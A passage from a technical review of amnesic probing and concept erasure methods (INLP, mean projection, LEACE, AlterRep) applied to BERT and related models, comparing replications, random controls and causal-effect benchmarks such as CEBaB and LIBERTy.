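BERT learns by predicting masked (hidden) words. Its final layer produces a vector for each position, and a word-prediction layer turns this vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Elazar and colleagues asked which grammatical information this last step uses. They studied a word's grammatical relation to another word, its part of speech (in fine and coarse categories), the type of named entity it belongs to, and whether it begins or ends a phrase.

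For each concept, they ran INLP on the vectors of 100,000 randomly chosen words, applied the resulting projection to BERT's final vectors, and passed the projected vectors to the unchanged word-prediction layer. In the main experiment, the word to be predicted was visible in the input, so BERT mostly had to reproduce it. It did so about 94% of the time.

Two controls help test whether a drop in accuracy after INLP comes from losing the label. The random-direction control removes as many randomly chosen directions as INLP did, to measure how much deletion alone reduces accuracy. The selectivity control restores the missing information by attaching a learned code for the correct label to each treated vector and retraining the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the label can account for the drop.

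| Concept | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before (majority rate) | Word prediction after INLP | After random removal | After INLP with labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.00 (11.44) | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 (13.22) | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 (31.76) | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 (86.09) | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
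| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 (59.25) | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 (58.51) | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

The clearest evidence that BERT uses a property is for coarse part of speech. Removing it with INLP lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.65%. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Random removal lowered accuracy almost as much, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether BERT uses grammatical relations. When phrase boundaries were removed, accuracy rose slightly, from 94.00% to 94.21% in one test and 94.32% in another. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at this point in the network, and suggested that it may process them in earlier layers.

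Probes predicted phrase boundaries more accurately than grammatical relations, yet removing phrase boundaries had no effect. Across the six concepts, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was 0.085 (p = 0.871). These results show that high probe accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of removing a particular concept. The two may still be related in general, because with six data points even a fairly strong correlation would not reach statistical significance.

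Comparing accuracy after restoring the labels with the original 94% makes the selectivity control too lenient. Accuracy often exceeded 94%, but Elazar and colleagues found that the labels and retraining add 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been removed, so 97% to 98% is a fairer target. Accuracy reached that target for coarse part of speech but only 73.78% for grammatical relations, so INLP must have removed something other than the relation. Even a full recovery would not prove that INLP removed only the label, because the retrained layer can learn to use remaining information that the original layer ignored. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that INLP may have removed unrelated properties without lowering the final score.

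### Which words and layers depend on part of speech

BERT's training masks the words it has to predict, so a second version of the experiment masked them too. Accuracy was 56.98% before removal. Removing coarse part of speech lowered it to 33.28%, while removing random directions lowered it to 54.55%.

BERT's accuracy fell from 82.29% to 16.64% for determiners such as "the" and from 78.01% to 4.28% for conjunctions, but only from 42.91% to 34.26% for nouns. Random removal left accuracy for determiners at 83.53%. This pattern makes sense if BERT relies on part of speech, because a language has very few conjunctions, and knowing that the next word is one nearly determines which word it is. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. These details are stronger evidence than the overall drop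 that INLP removed part of speech, since they match the errors expected from a model without that information.

Elazar and colleagues also removed concepts from earlier layers and ran the remaining layers on the altered representations. When the input words were not masked, the later layers restored much of what INLP had removed. After removal at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers predicted coarse part of speech with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The later layers presumably used the non-linear traces that INLP leaves.

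The layers where removing a concept harmed predictions most were often not the ones where probes were most accurate. With visible words, probes predicted part of speech with more than 80% accuracy in every layer, but removing it did the most harm at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points. With masked words, removing it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes were accurate only towards the end of the network.

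The classifiers in INLP can use any feature that correlates with the labels, so the removed information only approximates the grammatical concept. Elazar and colleagues therefore warn against reading these results as straightforwardly causal. They also decline to rank the concepts by importance, because INLP removed a different number of directions for each one.

### How complete and selective the removal is

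Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured completeness and selectivity directly. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", in which the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They removed the subject's number (singular or plural) and used the nearer noun's number as the property that should stay unchanged.

The result was checked with separate probes, trained on sentences in which the two grammatical numbers were statistically independent. Completeness is 1 if the probe for the removed number gives singular and plural equal probability after the removal, and 0 if it remains certain. Selectivity is 1 if the predictions of the probe for the other number are unchanged. At the setting that best balanced completeness and selectivity, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity in BERT's last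 layer. RLACE scored similarly, at 0.30 and 0.78.

The completeness score seems to contradict Elazar and colleagues' finding that linear classifiers fell to the majority rate after INLP. Part of the explanation is that Elazar and colleagues trained new classifiers on the treated vectors, whereas Canby and colleagues kept the probes they had trained on ordinary vectors. BERT's word-prediction layer isn't retrained either, so the second test may come closer to what the model does with a treated vector. But Canby and colleagues point out a weakness in this test. Every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the probes were never trained on vectors resembling the treated ones, and their confident predictions may be meaningless.

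### The 2025 replication

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the BERT experiments for grammatical relations and both versions of part of speech, but could not obtain the data for the other three concepts. Besides INLP, they tried mean projection and LEACE, which equalise the class means and delete far fewer directions. They compared each method with a random control that deleted the same number of directions. The table gives word-prediction accuracy (%) for visible words. This accuracy was 94.12% before any removal.

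| Treatment | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| Random control for INLP | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random control for mean projection | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

For two of the three concepts, removing random directions did more harm than INLP. By the criteria of amnesic probing, INLP therefore gives no evidence that BERT uses either concept. For fine-grained part of speech, this reverses the original finding, where INLP lowered accuracy to 12.31% and random removal lowered it only to 56.47%. Mean projection and LEACE passed the random-removal control for all three concepts, whether or not the words were masked.

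The failed controls are less damaging to INLP than they appear, because the random control removed more dimensions than INLP did. INLP's directions overlap, so its totals are upper limits. For fine part of speech, the total was 765, but the number of independent directions in the test vectors fell by only 617. Random directions almost never overlap in this way, so removing 765 of them leaves three of the 768 dimensions. For grammatical relations, removing 779 random directions leaves no dimensions, and the accuracy of 4.67% is presumably what BERT gets by predicting the same word every time. In the original study, accuracy was still 56.47% after 585 random directions were removed. A control that removed 617 might therefore have reduced accuracy less than INLP did, and the original finding might have held.

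Even so, INLP changed the vectors far more than the other two methods. After fine part of speech was removed, the average cosine similarity between the original and treated vectors was 0.37 for INLP, 0.80 for mean projection and 0.95 for LEACE, where 1 means that the vectors have the same direction. The selectivity control also suggests that INLP changed the vectors more. With the labels restored, accuracy reached 96.6% to 96.8% for every concept after mean projection and LEACE, but only 87.06% for grammatical relations and 92.23% for fine part of speech after INLP.

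The replication also makes it harder to say how much BERT relies on a concept. Removing coarse part of speech with INLP lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points in the original study and 21 in the replication. In the replication, the drop was only 7 points with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. The concept that mattered most also changed, from grammatical relations under INLP to fine part of speech under the other two methods. Incomplete removal may explain some of the smaller effects, since after mean projection or LEACE a new linear classifier could still predict grammatical relations and fine part of speech about three points better than always guessing the most common label. It can't explain the smaller effects for coarse part of speech, where the classifier did worse than that baseline.

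The difference between the results for mean projection and LEACE is especially informative because, in principle, the two methods remove the same directions. Amnesic probing keeps the word-prediction layer fixed, so the layer's output depends on how far the vectors have moved as well as on what information was removed. An effect size from amnesic probing therefore depends on both the concept and the removal method.

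Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run for each result but say that other runs gave similar numbers. They recommend mean projection as the default because it takes less computation, with LEACE as a further check. Even when a drop passes the random control, it could still come from removing a concept correlated with part of speech, since random directions are unlikely to contain such a concept.

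### Tests with a known answer

We can't check whether amnesic probing gave the right answer about phrase boundaries, because nobody knows independently whether BERT uses them. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) looked for a task in which the answer is known and chose natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the dataset they used, the second sentence replaces a single noun phrase in the first. For example, "She owns a dog" implies "She owns an animal", but "She doesn't own a dog" doesn't imply "She doesn't own an animal".

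Two features determine the answer in this dataset. One is whether the new phrase is more general than the original, more specific or unrelated. The other is the context's monotonicity, meaning whether it preserves or reverses the direction of the inference. A model that does well should depend on both. Rozanova and colleagues used INLP to remove each feature from the final vector of a RoBERTa model, a close relative of BERT. They also removed the combination of the two, and finally the correct answer itself. Before removal, the model answered 79.79% of the questions correctly.

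| Concept removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | Probe accuracy after (%) | Change in main-task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between phrases | 80.58 | 40.23 | +0.06 |
| Monotonicity | 87.65 | 41.43 | −0.09 |
| Both combined | 64.48 | 20.53 | +0.32 |
| Correct answer | 78.05 | 40.56 | −1.57 |

Amnesic probing would imply that this model uses neither feature, nor even the information about the answer it gives. A second RoBERTa model lost 16.53 points when the researchers removed information about the correct answer, but it too lost almost nothing when they removed either feature alone.

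Rozanova and colleagues think it unlikely that the model found a shortcut that makes the two features unnecessary, and a shortcut wouldn't explain the last row of the table. They suspect that INLP removed too little. The features have only two or three classes, so each round deletes few directions from a very large space, and the vectors may hold many redundant copies of the same information. The model may well recover non-linear traces that INLP's classifiers can't detect. Rozanova and colleagues discount such traces because the model's last layer is linear, but in the standard implementation, RoBERTa's classification head has a non-linear hidden layer before the final linear one. A linear layer alone could hardly keep 78% accuracy on vectors from which a new linear classifier gets the answer right only 41% of the time.

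The random control didn't help either, because deleting a few random directions affected accuracy no more than INLP did. The opposite problem arose with grammatical relations in BERT, where INLP and the random control both destroyed nearly all accuracy. The control is informative only between these extremes. The phrase boundaries in BERT had two classes each, and INLP removed 36 and 22 directions for them. They are therefore close to the case Rozanova and colleagues describe, and the absence of an effect is weak evidence that BERT ignores them.

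### Keeping only the concept

Rozanova and colleagues proposed the reverse intervention, which they call mnestic probing. Amnesic probing gives the model Px, the vector without the directions that INLP found. Mnestic probing gives it the rest:

x − Px

This test keeps only the directions that INLP found and measures how quickly the model's accuracy recovers as each round adds more of them. Accuracy rose sharply with the directions for the correct answer or for the two features combined, and almost as sharply with those for the relation between phrases. With the directions for monotonicity, it rose barely faster than with random directions.

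A drop in accuracy after amnesic removal suggests that the model needs the deleted directions, while a recovery in the mnestic test suggests that the kept directions are enough. If a model encodes a concept twice, it can perform well with either copy removed, so the mnestic test can detect use of the concept that the amnesic test misses. However, random controls for the mnestic test give inconsistent results. In some trials, keeping as few as three random directions restored the model's full accuracy, while in others keeping a similar number left it far lower. A single random comparison could therefore be misleading, and Rozanova and colleagues recommend using several. The kept directions may also carry features correlated with the intended one.

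### Refitting the probe after a deletion

Jiang also tested INLP on tasks with a known answer, and it did much better. Jiang trained small four-layer networks of several types, with 128 numbers per vector. In one task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In another, it tracks a sequence of permutations. The concept to remove was the correct output, so a valid test should find that the network relies on it.

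Many researchers delete only the direction of a single probe. In these two tasks, a new probe that Jiang fitted to the treated vectors was as accurate as the old one, so the deletion had not removed the concept. It reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that they did not use the concept. INLP reduced accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%.

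If removing random directions as a control does too much damage, INLP and the control can be compared at a smaller, equal number of directions. Jiang did this for a third task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested. INLP removed 100 of the 128 directions, the study's limit. In the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, this eliminated 93% of accuracy above chance, but removing 100 random directions also eliminated 59%. At 32 directions, the losses were 83% and 4%. The contrast was clearer, but the removal was less complete.

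INLP removed the concepts less completely from two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which Jiang trained further on the odd-or-even and bracket tasks. Their vectors have 768 coordinates, and INLP brought probes down to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before it reached a limit of 256 directions. On the odd-or-even task, it still reduced the two models' accuracy above chance by 71% and 89%, while removing random directions reduced it by 2% and 1%. Because part of the concept remained, Jiang treats the INLP figures as lower bounds.

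Removing a concept without hurting performance doesn't prove that the network didn't use it. In one of the small networks, INLP needed 23 directions to remove the concept, and a new probe then scored 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%. The network still solved the task as well as before, but it would have been wrong to conclude that it didn't use the concept. It must have had some other access to it, perhaps in a non-linear form. Refitting the probe would have caught the incomplete deletions described above, but it didn't reveal this problem.

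### Recent uses

Researchers now use INLP to test whether a model relies on encoded information in studies that are mainly about something else. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how language models memorise wrong answers. They trained small Transformers on invented people and relationships, and asked questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work out the answer, a model must first identify Adam's mentor, called the bridge entity. The researchers replaced 5% of the training answers with random names, which a model can only memorise. In principle, it could do so without identifying the mentor.

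Du and colleagues used INLP to remove the bridge entity from one layer at a time, until a probe identified it less than 10% of the time. As expected, this reduced the probability the model gave to correct answers on new questions. The probability of the memorised wrong answers also fell, especially at layer 2, but by less. They concluded that memorisation builds on the model's ordinary reasoning.

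Their random baseline removed a single direction, whereas INLP ran for up to three rounds with 20 possible bridge entities and so may have removed as many as 60 of the 256 dimensions. Removing that many dimensions could by itself cause some of the harm to memorised answers. The conclusion has other support, though, because the connections inside the model that the researchers traced to correct answers largely overlapped with those they traced to memorised ones.

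*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) uses a better-matched control, with LEACE in place of INLP. Probes had found weak information about cosmic dust in the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, and the researchers tested whether a later prediction relied on it. LEACE reduced the share of variance in dust that a probe could explain from 26.4% to 1.4%. The researchers also fitted LEACE to shuffled dust labels, so that the same procedure made a removal of the same size but with no real target. Among the fifth of the examples most affected by dust, removing the real dust information harmed the prediction no more than this control did.

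A result like this could also mean that the test was too weak to detect an effect. To check, the researchers erased a second quantity from the same output, the difference that an additional type of input made to the prediction. This time the explained variance fell by 1.9 percentage points more than with the shuffled control (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Because the test could detect reliance, the lack of an effect for dust is much more informative than the lack of an effect for phrase boundaries in BERT.

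## The effect of deleting a concept and the effect of changing it

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a concept at all. To explain a particular prediction, people often need to know how changing the concept would have affected it, such as how a model would have rated a CV if the applicant had been a man instead of a woman. INLP can't be used for this because it can only delete the concept.

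### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) defined the causal effect of a concept on a classifier's predictions in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. Their example is a classifier that detects bicycles in photographs. If photographs of bicycles usually show cars too, the answer "bicycle" will be correlated with the presence of cars, even if the classifier ignores them. To find out whether cars affect the answers, one would remove only the cars from the photographs and see whether the answers change.

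The notation do(C = c) describes this kind of edit: it means that someone sets the concept C to the value c, instead of picking out the cases in which C already has that value. For a model f, the average causal concept effect of changing C from c to c′ is

CaCE(c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

where E is the average over the inputs X that would arise under each setting. Goyal and colleagues could compute this exactly for simple drawings of coloured bars. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. When they recoloured the test bars, the network's answers stayed the same, so colour had no effect despite its strong correlation with the right answer.

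The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay as they are. Goyal and colleagues note that this fails for mutually exclusive concepts. For example, changing a street scene to night also removes the midday sun.

An average can also hide a great deal. If a change raises the predicted rating of half the inputs and lowers the rating of the other half by the same amount, the average effect is zero. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, therefore focused on the effect for a single input x, which they call the individual causal concept effect:

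ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

Here u is the situation that led to x, such as a particular dinner that someone reviewed. It stays fixed while the concept changes. The formula still contains an average because the same dinner could lead to differently worded reviews. The model outputs a probability for each class, so the effect is a list of the changes in those probabilities.

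INLP produces a different quantity. If enc(x) is the vector for the input, N the classifier that turns vectors into predictions, and P the projection, the estimate is

N′(P · enc(x)) − N(enc(x))

In amnesic probing, N′ is the same as N. Abraham and colleagues instead define N′ as a new classifier trained on the projected vectors. Neither version's formula includes the intended new value c′.

### Three questions about one review

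Abraham and colleagues illustrate their data with the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." If the food had been bad, the review might have begun with "Terrible lobster", and if the reviewer had not mentioned the food, it would have read "Excellent decor, but rude waiter." INLP gives the model the vector of the original review with the food information deleted, which does not directly show what the model would predict in either case. The edited vector may not belong to any review that a person could write.

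An example shows how much the effect of deleting a concept can differ from the effect of changing it. Suppose one coordinate of a review's vector is 2 if the review describes the food as good, −2 if it describes the food as bad and 1 if it doesn't mention food. The model predicts three stars plus half of this coordinate.

| Treatment of the review | Food coordinate | Predicted stars | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
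| None (good food) | 2 | 4 | |
| Food changed to bad | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Food not mentioned | 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Food coordinate deleted | 0 | 3 | −1 |

Deleting food information from a review's representation gives the same result as leaving food out of the review only if the representations of reviews that don't mention food are zero along the deleted direction, which INLP does not ensure.

Training a new classifier on the projected vectors does not solve the problem. If the three kinds of review are equally common and nothing else in the vector contains information about the food, the new classifier's best prediction is the average of 4, 2 and 3.5, or about 3.2 stars. LEACE with the original classifier gives the same figure, because it moves the food coordinate to its average instead of to zero. The estimated effect is about −0.8, and it would become more negative if the training data contained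 more complaints about food. The effect of leaving food out of this review would still be −0.5.

The labels also determine what the method deletes. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) left out cases without a value for the concept when they fitted LEACE, so their projection removes only the distinction between good and bad. The treated vector can still indicate that the reviewer discussed the food. If the labels instead record only whether a review mentions food, the model may still be able to distinguish good food from bad after the deletion. This can happen when reviews of good and bad food lie equally far on either side of the reviews that don't mention food. The reviews that mention food and those that don't then have the same mean along that direction, so linear guarding doesn't require deleting it.

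Some concepts, such as grammatical number, can't be left out of an English sentence. Canby and colleagues point out that changing a vector from singular to plural corresponds to replacing "boy" with "boys", but no English sentence corresponds to a vector with number removed.

### Reviews edited one aspect at a time

Abraham and colleagues built the CEBaB dataset to check estimates against true effects. They took 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them. Each rewrite had to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, and keep the rest of the review the same. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five workers then labelled the aspects in each text, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. In 99% of the rewrites, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the one the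 crowdworker had been asked to produce.

The difference between the model's outputs for two versions of a review that differ in only one aspect label serves as the true effect. The following table shows the average effects of changing the food label, in stars, on the human ratings and on the predictions of a BERT model trained to predict them.

| Change in food | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
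|---|---|---|
| Bad to good | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Bad to unmentioned | +1.37 | +1.00 |
| Good to unmentioned | −1.02 | −0.82 |

BERT had learned effects close to those in the human ratings, although its training set contained only one version of each review. Changing a review's description of the food from bad to good affected BERT's predictions almost twice as much as removing the negative description.

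The pairs are not perfect. In one, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" became "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The label for ambiance changed from negative to unmentioned, as the worker had intended, but the overall rating also rose from one star to five. The apparent effect of ambiance in this pair therefore comes mostly from reversing the reviewer's general opinion.

The score of an explanation method is its average error over the pairs:

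Error = average of Dist(f(x′) − f(x), estimate)

where x′ is the edited version of x, and Dist is one of three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects. It is 0 if they are the same, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite. L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which depends on direction and size. The norm difference compares only the sizes.

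Suppose the true effect moves 0.4 of the probability from five stars to one star, while a method estimates that only 0.1 moves. The cosine distance is 0 because the estimate has the right direction, but the other two distances are both about 0.42.

### How INLP scored

The simplest method in the comparison uses real reviews in place of edited ones. To estimate the effect of changing the food in a review from good to bad, it picks another review with bad food and otherwise matching labels, then subtracts the model's prediction for the original review from its prediction for the match. A classifier predicts the labels, so the method doesn't need human labels for the test reviews.

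CONEXP takes the difference between the model's average prediction for reviews with one value of the concept and its average for reviews with another. TCAV measures how sensitive each output is to a small move along a concept's direction, and ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the concepts. The S-Learner fits a simple model that estimates the predictions from the labels of all the concepts, and CausaLM trains a second language model that lacks the concept. The table shows the errors for BERT with five rating classes, where lower is better.

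| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched real review | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues judged the matched review best overall. INLP tied with it on direction, since the gap between 0.59 and 0.61 is within the variation between training runs. This is impressive because INLP had no information about the intended change or the test review's labels. But INLP did worse than random guessing on size.

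The averages for food suggest why INLP could get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. The predicted rating falls when praise for the food is changed to criticism or left out, and rises when criticism is changed to praise or left out. Deleting the food information tends to move the prediction towards the middle, which is the right direction in all these cases. But INLP gives the same estimate for reversing an opinion as for leaving it out, so it can't get both sizes right when one effect is almost twice the other. If a review doesn't mention food, INLP can't get even the direction right for both adding praise and adding criticism, because these have opposite effects.

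Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that INLP can estimate a change well only if the new value is "unknown", meaning that the review doesn't express an opinion on the aspect. Their main scores still average over all changes, so they partly measure INLP on a task it cannot perform.

Whether INLP ties with the best methods at estimating an effect's direction also depends on the model and the number of classes. It matched them for RoBERTa with five classes, at a cosine distance of 0.58. For GPT-2, its distance was 1.00, no better than a random guess, while the matched review and the S-Learner both scored 0.59. For an LSTM, an older type of network, INLP scored 0.74 and the other two 0.64. For BERT with only three classes, INLP's distance rose to 0.69, compared with 0.54 for the S-Learner. With two classes, it was 0.79, compared with 0.64 for CONEXP.

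Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP did well because it uses the original model, as the matched review does, whereas CausaLM trains a new one. The other results only weakly support this. TCAV also uses the original model's internal vectors but did no better than chance on direction, and INLP itself failed on GPT-2. Also, by their formula, the INLP estimate uses the original encoder but not the original classifier. Training a new classifier can change predictions in ways unrelated to how the original one used food.

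Other choices may have affected INLP's scores too. The team ran ten rounds, although classifiers could no longer detect the concept after four or five, so the later rounds probably removed other information. They also describe INLP's classifier as detecting whether a concept is present. If this means it separated reviews that mention an aspect from those that don't, the projection could have left reviews of good and bad food distinguishable, which would make the estimated effects too small.

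### Using INLP's directions to set a new value

Researchers can also use INLP's directions to change a concept's value instead of deleting it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* introduced a method of this kind, called AlterRep. For a concept with two values, it replaces a vector x with

Px ± α Σ |uᵢ · x| uᵢ

The uᵢ are INLP's directions, scaled to length one. Px is the part of x that INLP would keep. AlterRep adds back the components along these directions, but gives them all the sign that makes INLP's classifiers predict the chosen value. A plus sign produces one value and a minus sign the other, whatever the original value was. The constant α scales the added components.

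The study applied AlterRep to sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy", with the verb "is" hidden. The hidden verb should agree with "skater", because the verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love". If BERT uses clause boundaries correctly, changing the vector to encode that the verb is inside the clause should push BERT towards "are", which agrees with "officers", and changing it to encode that the verb is outside should push BERT towards "is". Changing the vectors in BERT's middle layers shifted the predictions in these directions. Deleting the boundary information could also show that predictions change, but the rules of grammar give much less indication of which direction to expect.

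Canby and colleagues compared deleting a concept with INLP and changing it with AlterRep, using the same INLP classifiers for both. AlterRep scored 1.00 for completeness, compared with 0.33 for INLP, and 0.72 for selectivity, compared with 0.78 for INLP. Before any intervention, BERT ranked the correct verb form higher in 98.62% of the sentences. After AlterRep changed the subject's number, BERT almost always ranked the wrong form higher at most settings. If the intervention had only deleted the number, BERT would have chosen between the forms at chance. Some of the gap in completeness may come from the test, however, because its probes were not trained on vectors without a grammatical number.

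AlterRep still doesn't measure the causal concept effect, because the user chooses α. The relative-clause study used α = 4, which makes each component four times as large as in the original vector. A change this large can show that a model responds to a concept, but an actual change in the sentence might move the vector much less.

Guerner and colleagues take the size from real data instead. They keep Px and add the deleted part of another vector, g, from an example that has the intended value c′. They then average the predictions over many such examples:

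Σ N(Px + (I − P)g) · p(g | c′)

The sum runs over the vectors g, and p(g | c′) is how often each occurs among examples with the value c′. This estimate depends on the intended value, so the formula for changing good food to bad now differs from the one for changing bad food to good. On CEBaB, using it improved the estimates from both INLP and LEACE. For INLP, it improved the size of the estimates but not their direction, which fits the explanation that a single deletion can often get the direction right but cannot set the size.

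### Counterfactuals from a known causal model

CEBaB's true effects depend on how people edit reviews. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) scored better on CEBaB by asking a large language model to rewrite each review with one concept changed. The better scores could mean that the rewrites capture causal effects well, or only that language models edit short reviews much as people do.

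*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids human editing by specifying the whole process that generates the data. Equations determine each concept's value from the concepts that influence it and random noise. GPT-4o turns these values into a text, following a template and a description of the supposed author. To change a concept, the researchers set its new value, keep the noise, template and author the same, recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. They turn off random word choice, so differences between the texts come from the changed values.

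LIBERTy also measures a slightly different effect from CEBaB. CEBaB's editors tried to keep all other aspects fixed. In LIBERTy, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience, if the equations make these depend on gender, so the measured effect includes these consequences.

LIBERTy has datasets for screening CVs, predicting workplace violence against nurses and diagnosing diseases from forum posts. Toker and colleagues tested concept erasure only on the disease dataset, using LEACE rather than INLP. A symptom can be absent, so they treat erasing it as making it absent. Erasure would not have had a well-defined meaning for the CVs or the interviews with nurses. Gender, for example, can't be absent in their data, since an applicant is either male or female.

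LIBERTy scores each method by its error, the mean of CEBaB's three distances, and by order-faithfulness, a criterion from Gat and colleagues. A method is order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. The order-faithfulness score is the share of output classes for which a method puts two changes to the same text in the right order, so random ordering would score about 0.5. The table compares LEACE with the best of the matching methods, which finds similar posts using a network trained to diagnose the disease.

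| Explained model | Error, LEACE | Error, matching | Order-faithfulness, LEACE | Order-faithfulness, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.79 |

Matching had an advantage on DeBERTa-v3 because the network that measured similarity was also a DeBERTa model trained for the same task. On the other two models, matching was still clearly better. LEACE's average order-faithfulness was no better than that of a random ordering.

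Part of the problem may be that even here, erasing a symptom differs from making it absent. LEACE moves posts with the symptom and posts without it to the same average. If a share q of the posts mention the symptom, the average vector of those posts moves only 1 − q of the way towards the average for posts without it. That is half the distance for a symptom in half the posts, and a fifth for one in 80% of them. LEACE will therefore tend to underestimate the effect of removing a symptom more when the symptom is common, which can also rank the symptoms' effects in the wrong order. Toker and colleagues chose the changes at random, so some presumably added a symptom, which erasure cannot do.

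Language-model rewrites, the best method on CEBaB, also did poorly, with an average error of 0.55 across all the datasets and models, compared with 0.34 for the best of the matching methods. Toker and colleagues conclude that rewrites scored well on CEBaB because they resembled human edits. LIBERTy's texts are synthetic and its equations simplify the world, but an explanation only has to describe how the model responds to those texts.

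LEACE was somewhat more useful for ranking the seven symptoms by their overall importance to a model. It put 12 to 14 of the 21 possible pairs in the right order, depending on the model, while the best matching method got 17 to 19 right. For DeBERTa-v3, the three most important symptoms were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness. LEACE's top three had headache in place of facial pain.

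## Why INLP cannot control for confounders

CEBaB compares two versions of a review that differ in one aspect. Ordinary data rarely contain such pairs, and reviews that praise the food often praise the service too. Because the two are correlated, service is a confounder for food if it also affects a model's predictions. Even a model that ignored food would then tend to give higher ratings to reviews that praise the food.

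Controlling for a confounder means preventing it from contributing to the estimate, for example by comparing only reviews with equally good service. Among the methods they tested, Abraham and colleagues list confounder control only for CausaLM and the S-Learner. INLP has none. Their table also lists none for the matched-review baseline, although choosing a review whose other labels match is a way of holding the other aspects fixed.

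### A model that ignores food

Suppose a review's vector has two coordinates, f for food and s for service. Each is 1 if the review calls that aspect good and −1 if it calls it bad, and both values are equally common. Food and service agree in 80% of reviews, perhaps because well-run restaurants hire both good cooks and good waiters. The model outputs s. Changing only what a review says about the food would never change the output, so food's true effect is zero.

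INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict food. The coordinate f determines food exactly, so the classifier uses f and the projection sets f to zero. The next classifier can use only s, but service agrees with food in 80% of reviews, so the classifier still predicts food with 80% accuracy. This is above the 50% expected from guessing, so INLP removes s as well. All the reviews are now at the origin, where the model's output is 0.

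Before the removal, the average output for reviews with good food was

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

After INLP removes food, the model's output is 0. INLP therefore estimates that removing food changes the output by −0.6 on average for these reviews, although the model never used food.

Mean projection and LEACE give the same average. The mean vector is (1, 0.6) for reviews with good food and (−1, −0.6) for reviews with bad food, so both methods delete the direction (1, 0.6), which has a service component. LEACE changes the output from s to s − 0.6f, and mean projection changes it to (s − 0.6f)/1.36.

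| Food | Service | Share of reviews | Output before | After INLP | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Good | Bad | 10% | −1 | 0 | −1.18 | −1.6 |
| Bad | Good | 10% | 1 | 0 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| Bad | Bad | 40% | −1 | 0 | −0.29 | −0.4 |
| Good (average) | | | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

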